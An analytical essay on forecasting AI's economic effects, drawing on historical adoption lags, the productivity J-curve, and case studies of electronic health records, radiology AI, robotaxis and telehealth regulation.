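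Most firms that have adopted AI use it lightly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing rapidly.

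The Census figures also show why it is hard to predict a ceiling from an early curve. AI use rose from 17.3 percent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 percent about eleven months later. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the logistic formula gives a growth rate of 0.50 a year, and AI use reaches half of all firms by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. If the ceiling is 50 percent, the growth rate is 0.69 a year, and use is already nearly halfway to the ceiling and reaches 45 percent around the start of 2030. Both curves fit the two Census figures exactly. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know what AI will be worth to the firms that don't use it yet, as Griliches did for corn on dry land.

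### First use and old lags

Treating first use as full use makes a forecast too high. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily do a fifth of their work with it, and the 37 percent who use it less often do a fiftieth, AI has a part in 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.37 × 0.02 = 3.9 percent of work. A forecaster who counted all 53 percent as full users would overstate the effect more than thirteenfold. The fifth and the fiftieth are invented, but the gap would be large with any plausible shares.

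Confusing how many people use a technology with how much they use it can later make a forecast too low. Once nearly everyone has tried a technology, the share of users stops rising, but people may still come to use it much more, so its effects may not have peaked. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from about 40 percent in 2025 to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the share using it daily doubled from 8 to 16 percent.

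Forecasters also err by assuming that a new technology will take as long to arrive as old ones did. The 45-year average includes many poor countries, and it covers ships, railways and electricity, which needed ports, track and wires. AI reaches most of its users through phones and computers they already own. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared its adoption with that of the personal computer and the internet. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites their work for the finding that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have one.

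The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is. Buying a computer was a large commitment, whereas anyone with a browser can try a chatbot in a minute, so having used AI once means less than having owned a computer did. AI also spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already widespread. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, as Allen reports it, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12 percent used it every day. Still, a forecaster who assumed that people had to wait for new wiring before they could use AI would be wrong about its arrival by decades.

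The gap between countries in how much they use AI looks much more like the old pattern. By August 2025 Anthropic had usage data for its model Claude from more than 150 countries. Relative to their working-age populations, Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the world average, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. These figures cover only one company's product, but like the internet row of the table above, they show a short lag and a wide gap in use.

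Past adoption lags may also be a better guide to how AI spreads inside firms. Unlike the railways Mansfield studied, which had to buy locomotives, a firm that adopts AI buys little equipment, but it still has to reorganise work around the tool. AI systems that help with their own installation could shorten that stage, so even for firms a forecaster should not simply assume the railways' eight-year lag.

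### Ding's argument and its limits

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology affects the economy when people adopt it across many sectors, and that invention alone does little. He calls the assumption that invention is enough the innovation fallacy. Kapoor uses this argument in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* to predict that AI will take far longer to change the economy than its capabilities suggest, perhaps decades. His main example is health care. Software could already transcribe a consultation, but it sometimes invented things the patient had not said, and clinics also had to deal with privacy rules, existing routines and staff training.

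So far the evidence on output supports Ding. AI models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 with little effect on aggregate productivity, and an obvious reason is that people used them lightly.

Kapoor's conclusion about speed does not follow from Ding's argument, though. A technology's effects can depend on adoption whether adoption is fast or slow. Health care, Kapoor's example of a slow sector, was slightly ahead of the average by October 2026, with 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses using AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. These figures again measure only first use, and a clinic that uses AI to transcribe some of its notes has not transformed its care. But they do suggest that the obstacles Kapoor lists hold back deep use more than first use.

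Invention and diffusion are also hard to separate. Southern farmers could not adopt hybrid corn until someone had bred a hybrid for the South, so what looked like slow diffusion was largely a delay in invention. Griliches and Mansfield both found that more profitable technologies spread faster, and a more capable or more reliable model is more profitable to use. If a hospital does not use a transcription tool because it hallucinates, laboratory progress in reducing hallucinations would speed the tool's adoption. A forecaster who ignored capabilities because of Ding's argument would miss one of the main things that determine the growth rate b.

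Some economic effects do not depend on wide adoption. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has surged, partly because of the demand that companies expect in future. The prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up headline inflation in the United States, even though most firms hardly use AI. Research could be another exception, because a discovery made by a few laboratories can benefit people who have never used the tool that produced it. Ding's argument is strongest for gains from millions of people doing their ordinary work differently, which make up most of what the task-based forecasts count.

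## Reorganisation and complementary investment

Reorganised work is only one of the complementary assets a new technology may need. The economist David Teece observes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, that a company can almost never profit from new know-how alone, because it also needs things like marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support.

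Some of these assets are generic, meaning a firm can use them for many products. A factory that makes running shoes needs little more than new sole moulds to make a different shoe. Others are cospecialized, meaning the asset and the innovation depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed cars with rotary engines. A firm can hire generic assets quickly, but it builds cospecialized ones cautiously because it loses the money if the innovation fails. Forecasters should therefore expect a longer delay when a technology depends on cospecialized assets.

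Teece asked who profits from an innovation, which is a different question from how much the innovation changes. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business two years later. Hospitals bought scanners from its rivals instead. If an inventor lacks a complement that another firm has, the inventor can fail without the technology slowing down. If nobody has built the complement yet, the whole economy has to wait for the benefits, as happened with the electric motor.

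### The electric motor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how belts carried the motion from this line shaft to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to it. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

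Manufacturers probably began driving machines with electricity in 1883, and at first they just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. These firms could shut down one department while another worked, and they typically saved 20 to 25 percent of their coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

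The larger gain came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials by overhead crane and build lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. A forecaster in 1890 who valued the motor by the coal it saved would still have greatly underestimated its effect, and one who expected the full effect within ten years would have been far too early.

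Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth rose sharply only near the end of that period. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

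Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrifying. Their old buildings were still usable, and replacing them was not profitable. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and build regional networks. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle the peak load of its own machine. The favourable investment climate of the 1920s let firms build new plants designed for electricity from the start.

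David and Wright attribute the surge to both electrification and changes in the labour market, which they regard as largely independent. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the restrictive laws that followed. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before, and employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. It is therefore hard to tell from the 1920s how much motors and new factory layouts would have achieved alone.

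### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989. Economists called this the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) lists three explanations they gave: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were coming but needed a long and costly transition.

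David attributed the weak productivity gains from computers mainly to the long transition to a new technology, though he thought mismeasurement played a part. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990. David judged that computerisation in the late 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had around 1900, roughly twenty years before productivity surged. American productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s, sooner than that parallel would suggest, though he had warned against using it to predict dates.

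Comparisons between firms are better evidence than a parallel between two technologies. *Computing Productivity* (2003), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, tracked 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, investment in computers added about as much to output as it cost. Over five to seven years, its contribution was as much as five times larger, which fits the idea that firms needed years to reorganise around the machines.

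In a 2002 study, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt combined data on firms' computers with a survey of how the firms organised work. Computers raised productivity more in firms that also used teams, gave workers more say in decisions and employed more skilled people. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms that combined computers with such practices were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither, and that firms that bought computers without changing the work could end up worse off. Good managers may be more likely to do both, so some of the 5 percent may be due to good management in general.

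### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics count a new machine as investment, but they count a month that employees spend redesigning their work only as a cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured productivity. A hypothetical firm produces output worth 100 a year. For three years, some of its staff work on a redesign, which reduces output by 3 a year. In year 4 they return to their usual jobs, and the redesign starts adding 2 a year to output. The firm uses the same hours and machinery throughout.

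| | Recorded output | Hidden investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Year 4 | 102 | 0 | 102 |

Measured productivity falls by 3 percent in year 1 and rises by about 5 percent in year 4. To correct these figures, a statistician adds any growth in hidden investment, which is unrecorded output, and subtracts any growth in what the hidden capital yields, which is an unrecorded input. In year 1 hidden investment rises by 3, which cancels the fall. In year 4 it drops by 3 and the hidden capital starts to yield 2, which together cancel the rise. True productivity has not changed, and the firm's gain is the return on the 9 it invested. On a graph, the error in measured productivity growth dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

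Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate hidden investment for the whole country. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software in a firm went with about $12 of market value. Investors would hardly pay that much for the hardware and software alone, so the rest presumably reflects the training, data and redesigned work that came with them. Adjusting for these assets put the level of TFP 15.9 percent above the official measure at the end of 2017. If the gap built up over 50 years, it amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The gap for hardware alone was only 3.7 percent in 2016 and had begun to close.

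The method works only if share prices are sensible. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, raises the possibility that markets are already paying for the later, rising part of AI's J-curve. Applying the method to 2026 share prices might therefore overstate how much hidden capital firms have built.

### Health records and telephone exchanges

RAND published one of the best-known forecasts of what computers would do for a single industry. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion would come from efficiency, such as shorter hospital stays and less paperwork for nurses. The rest, about $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion in doctors' offices, would come from safety,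 as software that warns doctors about drug interactions and dosages prevented errors.

They took savings reported in earlier studies and scaled them up to the whole country. They assumed that 90 percent of providers would adopt the systems, at a time when 20 to 25 percent of hospitals and 15 to 20 percent of doctors' offices had them. They also assumed that the systems could exchange records, that staff would use them effectively and that providers would change how they worked. When a study had found harm or no benefit, they generally blamed poor implementation. But they left out some likely savings, such as those from cheaper transactions, so they did not regard $81 billion as a best case.

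Hillestad and colleagues stated these conditions. They made a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if some other stated event happens, and wrote that the savings were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". One major obstacle they identified was that doctors and hospitals would pay for the systems while insurers would get most of the savings.

The conditions had less influence once the $77 billion figure reached policymakers. Hillestad (2005), in *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?*, put the figure and the advice "Government should act now" on the same slide. According to Health Imaging, the study's sponsors included GE Healthcare, Hewlett-Packard and Cerner, which sold electronic records. The trade publication McKnight's reports that the study is believed to have helped persuade Congress to put billions of stimulus dollars into electronic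 records in 2009.

Kellermann and Jones (2013), two RAND researchers who had not worked on the original study, checked its assumptions in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*. The table gives their main findings.

| Assumption in 2005 | Situation in 2013 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent of providers adopt | 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals used at least a basic system |
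| Systems exchange records | Rival companies' systems did not communicate, and providers had little incentive to demand it |
| Staff use them effectively | Few doctors liked them, and few products were easy to use |
| Care changes around them | Insurers still mostly paid for each service, and many systems existed mainly to support billing |

Low adoption alone explains much of the shortfall. In his 2008 Senate testimony, *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad attributed about 75 percent of the efficiency savings to hospitals and 25 percent to doctors' offices. Scaling the $77 billion to 2013 adoption gives 77 × (0.75 × 27/90 + 0.25 × 40/90), or about $26 billion. That figure is still too high, because some of these providers already had systems in 2005.

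A saving of $26 billion would have been less than 1 percent of the $2.8 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2013, too little to detect in the total. The $800 billion rise in annual spending since 2005, which RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013) compares with the forecast, is therefore weak evidence that the systems saved nothing. Studies of the systems themselves are better evidence, and Kellermann and Jones found that these studies had not shown the promised gains in safety and productivity.

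Kellermann and Jones blamed the missing savings on "shortcomings in the design, implementation, and use" of the systems, not on the 2005 analysis, and they expected the savings to arrive once the forecast's conditions held. Because those conditions had not yet been met, the $81 billion forecast was untested and had not failed. Congress needed to know how likely the conditions were, but the 2005 article gave no probability.

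American health care divides the costs and savings of a new system among thousands of organisations, but adoption can also be slow within a single company. AT&T owned most of the American telephone network and still took decades to replace its operators. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T started to install it widely only around 1920 and converted its last manual exchange in the late 1970s. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross study why it took so long.

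Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had built much of its business around them. Before machines could connect calls, AT&T had to adapt the equipment and its other operations, including the telephones and numbers that customers used. Even then, automatic switching was at first profitable only in large markets, and it spread as its cost fell and service areas grew. An exposure score for telephone operators in 1900 would have been close to 100 percent, but it would not have shown that the transition would take eighty years.

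### AI and measured productivity

The equivalent adjustments for AI can be small and hard to guess in advance. Greenstein describes VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists were less interested in the detection than in the coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who might otherwise never return for the filling. A test of the software's accuracy measures the gain per use, but dentists and patients benefit only when the patient gets the filling.

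Kristina McElheran and co-authors used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021 to study industrial AI, such as systems that inspect parts or predict when a machine will fail. Plants that adopted it became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and older plants lost the most. Some older plants dropped structured management practices while adopting it, which accounted for about a third of their losses.

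*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a study of AI in software development, cites the Census data as confirming a J-curve, with early disruption followed by improvement for most firms. The data support the dip well, but the recovery is less certain. Among plants that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison leaves out adopters that closed. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared, and a chatbot disrupts a production line less than a new inspection system does.

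Surveys of company profits show no upswing yet. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This measure misses growing benefits at companies that already report some, since a 1 percent rise in profit counts the same as a 10 percent rise. But the share should have risen if AI were starting to raise profits at many more companies.

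The recent pickup in national productivity mostly predates generative AI, as Carollo and colleagues noted, so it does not mark the start of an upswing from AI. The Federal Reserve researchers still expect productivity growth to increase further over the next several years, as companies build more data centres and as workers and firms learn to use AI better.

### When "the gains come later" is only an excuse

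A believer in the J-curve can explain weak productivity as investment and strong productivity as the return on it, so no result would count against the theory. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the delay the "definitive answer" to companies that ask where their returns on AI are, but a technology that will never pay off also looks disappointing in its early years. David, who popularised the comparison with electricity, cautioned that a later surge is not guaranteed and that firms may spend years on approaches that fail.

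One testable implication of the J-curve is that firms are making large hidden investments. By the arithmetic above, hiding one percentage point of productivity growth every year requires hidden investment to rise by at least a further 1 percent of output each year, or about $300 billion in the United States. After five years, firms would be spending some $1.5 trillion a year on unrecorded training and redesign, which surveys of how employees spend their time ought to detect.

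There is little sign so far that firms are reorganising their work around AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that most firms that have adopted AI use it lightly, which makes such reorganisation unlikely. For most firms in 2026, light use is a simpler explanation of the missing gains than a J-curve.

The theory would also be in doubt if firms that adopted AI and redesigned their work did no better after five to seven years than similar firms that did neither. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found the largest returns to computers over that interval. For firms that adopted generative AI in 2023, the interval ends between 2028 and 2030. Researchers would have to include firms that closed or gave up on AI, because otherwise adopters would seem to have recovered even if only some of them had.

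Forecasters can also commit to dates and conditions in advance. In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, costs are concentrated in the first 12 to 18 months and value emerges over 24 to 42 months. A company that adopted AI at the start of 2024 should see most of the value by the middle of 2027. RAND's forecast also had a date, since its longer adoption period ended in 2020. By 2021, according to US government figures, 96 percent of non-federal acute-care hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians had a certified electronic health record system. Slow adoption can no longer explain a failure to reach the savings RAND forecast, although incompatible records and fee-for-service payment still might.

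If the J-curve explains today's weak productivity figures, it also implies that later strong figures will overstate technical progress. For example, if measured TFP growth reached 3 percent a year in the early 2030s, part of it would be the return on training and redesign that firms paid for in the 2020s.

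## Rules, liability and professions as brakes and accelerators

A firm that has bought a new tool and reorganised its work may still need a regulator's approval, an insurer's cover or a licensed professional's signature before it can use the tool. Forecasts based on a technology's capabilities usually omit these requirements or treat them all as delays. Some requirements only delay adoption, but others limit it, and some institutions speed it up.

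### Delays, ceilings and pushes

A fixed delay moves the whole logistic curve later, a ceiling lowers its final level, K, and a push raises the growth rate, b, or lifts the ceiling. The table shows each effect on a hypothetical technology that would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.5 and reach half of its potential use in year 10.

| Case | Use in year 10 | Use in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No institutional effect | 50% | 99% |
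| Approval takes three years | 18% | 97% |
| Rules reserve 60 percent of uses for people | 20% | 40% |
| A subsidy raises the growth rate to 0.75 | 92% | 100% |

After ten years, a technology whose use is delayed is hard to tell apart from one whose use is capped, but after twenty years the delayed one is used more than twice as much. To know early on which obstacle a technology faces, a forecaster has to look at the rule itself.

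Approval usually delays adoption, often only briefly. The median time from submission to clearance was 142 days for AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Liability more often limits how widely AI is used. Insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, and Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that malpractice policies now often cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed. Licensing also limits use, because it reserves tasks for licence holders however well a machine does them. Payment rules can slow or speed adoption, since an insurer can refuse to pay for a service or pay extra for it.

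Labour agreements can limit automation for a fixed period. The contract that dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 bars fully automated equipment and runs until 2030. Public trust also limits automation, and that limit can tighten suddenly after an accident.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do better than radiologists.

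The ten years have now passed, and by the end of June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI medical devices, up from 60 at the end of 2016. About three-quarters of them were for radiology. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10 percent over the decade. Their average pay rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and in May 2026 one recruitment site listed 7,469 vacancies. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations.

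Gans, an economist who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what AI would be able to do, and it was partly right. In 2017, CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for a single condition in a single type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but had the general direction right.

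The advice also depended on a forecast of AI's impact, and it would have done harm if medical schools had followed it. American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so those who began in 2016 qualified in about 2021 or 2022. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and hospitals were already short of staff.

### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching. Suppose software had taken over all of the reading, and the other work had grown in proportion to the number of scans. With 25 percent more scans, radiologists would have had a fifth less work than before (0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80), a serious loss but far from the end of the profession. The number of scans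 would have had to rise by 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) to offset the automation fully. Radiologists who read scans remotely all day would have lost far more of their work.

Software has not taken over the reading of scans, partly because of the law. The FDA distinguishes assistive tools, which require a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, from autonomous tools, which don't. The maker of an assistive tool has to show only that the tool performs as well as products already on the market, while the maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the tool will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one.

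Payment rules reinforce the distinction. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software read alone would save the doctor's time but lose the fee. In terms of the four factors, an accurate program can have a large gain per use, but the rules limit the share the hospital realises.

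It is hard to say how many radiologists would lose their jobs without these rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulation allowed it, according to TechSpot. The hospitals' doctors' union, the Doctors Council (2026), objected and asked management to value "healers over algorithms". Both sides have money at stake, and neither statement measures how many jobs would be lost.

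For most of the decade, the rules probably mattered less than the fact that the products were narrow and radiologists had other work to do. Hospitals could not have replaced radiologists with software that only found collapsed lungs, even if regulators had allowed it. The rules matter more now that some products can handle a whole category of scan. Radiologists' organisations warned the FDA in 2020 that autonomous tools were premature, but European regulators approved software in 2022 that writes reports on healthy chest X-rays without a doctor, according to Fortune (2024). *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a European certification let the company Vara do the same for normal mammograms in 32 countries.

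American institutions have also started to encourage AI adoption. In June 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation, which brings priority review, to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). By December hospitals could use existing Medicare billing codes for software that checks routine chest scans for lung nodules and signs of heart disease (Yesil, *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools*, 2026).

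The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists about $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 radiologists used it to read about 74 percent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics using the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. A forecaster could have predicted the software's spread from the payment rule, but would have been wrong to infer that it benefited patients.

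### Forecasts of self-driving cars

Company leaders made many dated forecasts about driverless cars in the late 2010s. The table lists some of the best known.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | In late 2025 Tesla's paid robotaxi rides in Austin still had a safety monitor in the car |
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing, in high volume, in 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 |
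| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | People still drove almost all Lyft passengers in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and stopped in late 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
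| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to grade them every year until 2050. He also keeps a chart of 20 driverless-car forecasts by executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Brooks chose which forecasts to include, and he counts a service as driverless only if no remote human helps the car, which is a stricter test than a passenger would apply. The dates in the table would still be wrong under a more generous test.

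Rules had little to do with the early failures. Companies missed their 2019 to 2021 target dates for self-driving cars mainly because the cars could not yet drive well enough alone, so their forecasts were mistaken about capability more than they were examples of context neglect. Rules and public trust became important once the cars worked. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was slow to tell regulators everything that had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, closed the service the following year. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, kept its permits in the city.

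Many observers judged the whole technology by the Cruise episode. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" by the removal of robotaxis from the streets and warned of a possible new AI winter. Waymo then more than tripled its volume in 2025, to 15 million rides, and by late October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its fleet also roughly doubled in a year. Estimates that Brooks cites total about 1,800 cars for August 2025, and Bloomberg figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) total more than 3,600 for September 2026.

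Brooks's predictions have also been too slow here. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early, but he did not fully count it because remote workers help the cars. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it had passed that number by September. His prediction that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest cities will have such a service before 2028 still looks safe.

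The remote workers count against a claim that the car can drive without people, but in a forecast of how robotaxis will change transport they matter mostly as a cost, because the passenger rides without a driver either way. Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles in California's data for the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car can request advice without stopping.

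Waymo is still far short of the 2018 forecasts. In February 2026 it gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, around 6 percent of the million a day it had imagined. In California it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50 percent more than a year before but only 8 percent above its previous peak in April. Its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles there without a passenger in the third quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter.

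Regulators now affect where Waymo can grow more than whether it can operate. In August 2026 California approved an expansion that took its reported service area from five counties to 18. Waymo has also limited itself out of caution, stopping freeway use for more than two months in mid-2026. Its California rides fell during the pause.

The effect on jobs may also have begun. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that the company Gridwise found Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo caused the drop.

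### Telehealth in 2020

American doctors could have seen patients by video years before 2020, but few did. Medicare, which insures mainly people over 65, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to take the call. Doctors also usually needed a licence in the state where the patient was.

The rules on video visits changed within weeks of the start of the pandemic. Congress passed an emergency law on 6 March 2020, and on 17 March Medicare announced that it would pay for video visits with patients anywhere, including at home, at the same rate as in-person visits. The government said it would not penalise doctors who used ordinary video apps in good faith, and many states waived their licensing rules.

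According to the US health department, telehealth rose from 0.1 percent of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5 percent in April. Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold increase. The new rules caused only part of this, because patients were also afraid of infection and many clinics had closed. But without the change in payment, most doctors could not have afforded to move their work online so fast.

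Telehealth use then fell a long way, although most of the relaxed payment rules stayed in place. In Medicare's data, about 47 percent of patients had a telehealth visit in the second quarter of 2020, and about 13 percent did in the last quarter of 2023, still far above the level before the pandemic. The old rules had therefore held back real demand, but much of the demand at the peak came from the emergency.

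Investors who extrapolated from the peak lost heavily. In August 2020 the telehealth company Teladoc agreed to buy Livongo, which helps people manage chronic illness remotely, for $18.5 billion. In 2022 Teladoc wrote off more than $13 billion of the value of its acquisitions. A forecaster who assumed in January 2020 that Medicare's rules would not change would have been too low by a factor of about 60 for that year. Assuming in April that the rules had been the only obstacle would have led to forecasts that were too high for every year since.

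### Whether good technology sweeps the rules aside

Some people argue that institutions can only delay a good enough technology, so a long-run forecast can ignore the rules. They expect customers to demand the technology, companies to lobby for it, and lawmakers to give way.

This is partly true. Waymo won permission to expand as its service grew, and in Katz's statement a large employer openly asked for looser rules because the software could save it money. Companies can also pay to remove an obstacle. The maker of IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, got around the insurance problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors when they use it as the FDA label prescribes.

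Video calls were good enough for doctor's appointments long before March 2020, when regulators relaxed the rules on them because of COVID-19. Europe approved Oxipit's autonomous chest X-ray software in 2022, while the company was still preparing its American application in 2024. Some of that gap came from the company's choice about when to apply, but the software was much the same in both places. Rules can also speed adoption. A payment rule spread computer-aided mammography to most of the United States, even though the technology had no measured benefit.

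Better technology may make some obstacles worse for a while. An insurer concerned that one fault could harm many patients has more reason to worry as a program spreads to more hospitals, unless the program's error rate falls at least as fast as its use grows.

The objection also lacks a date, which a forecast needs. A forecaster can instead put a probability on the rule changing. Suppose a signature rule limits autonomous use to 10 percent of scans, but that use would reach 60 percent within five years if lawmakers dropped the rule now. If the chance of their doing so is 20 percent, the expected share in year 5 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent. Ignoring the rule gives 60 percent, and treating it as permanent gives 10. The 20 percent averages two quite different futures, so the forecaster should report both along with the odds.

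## Bottlenecks: why large gains in some tasks can mean small gains overall

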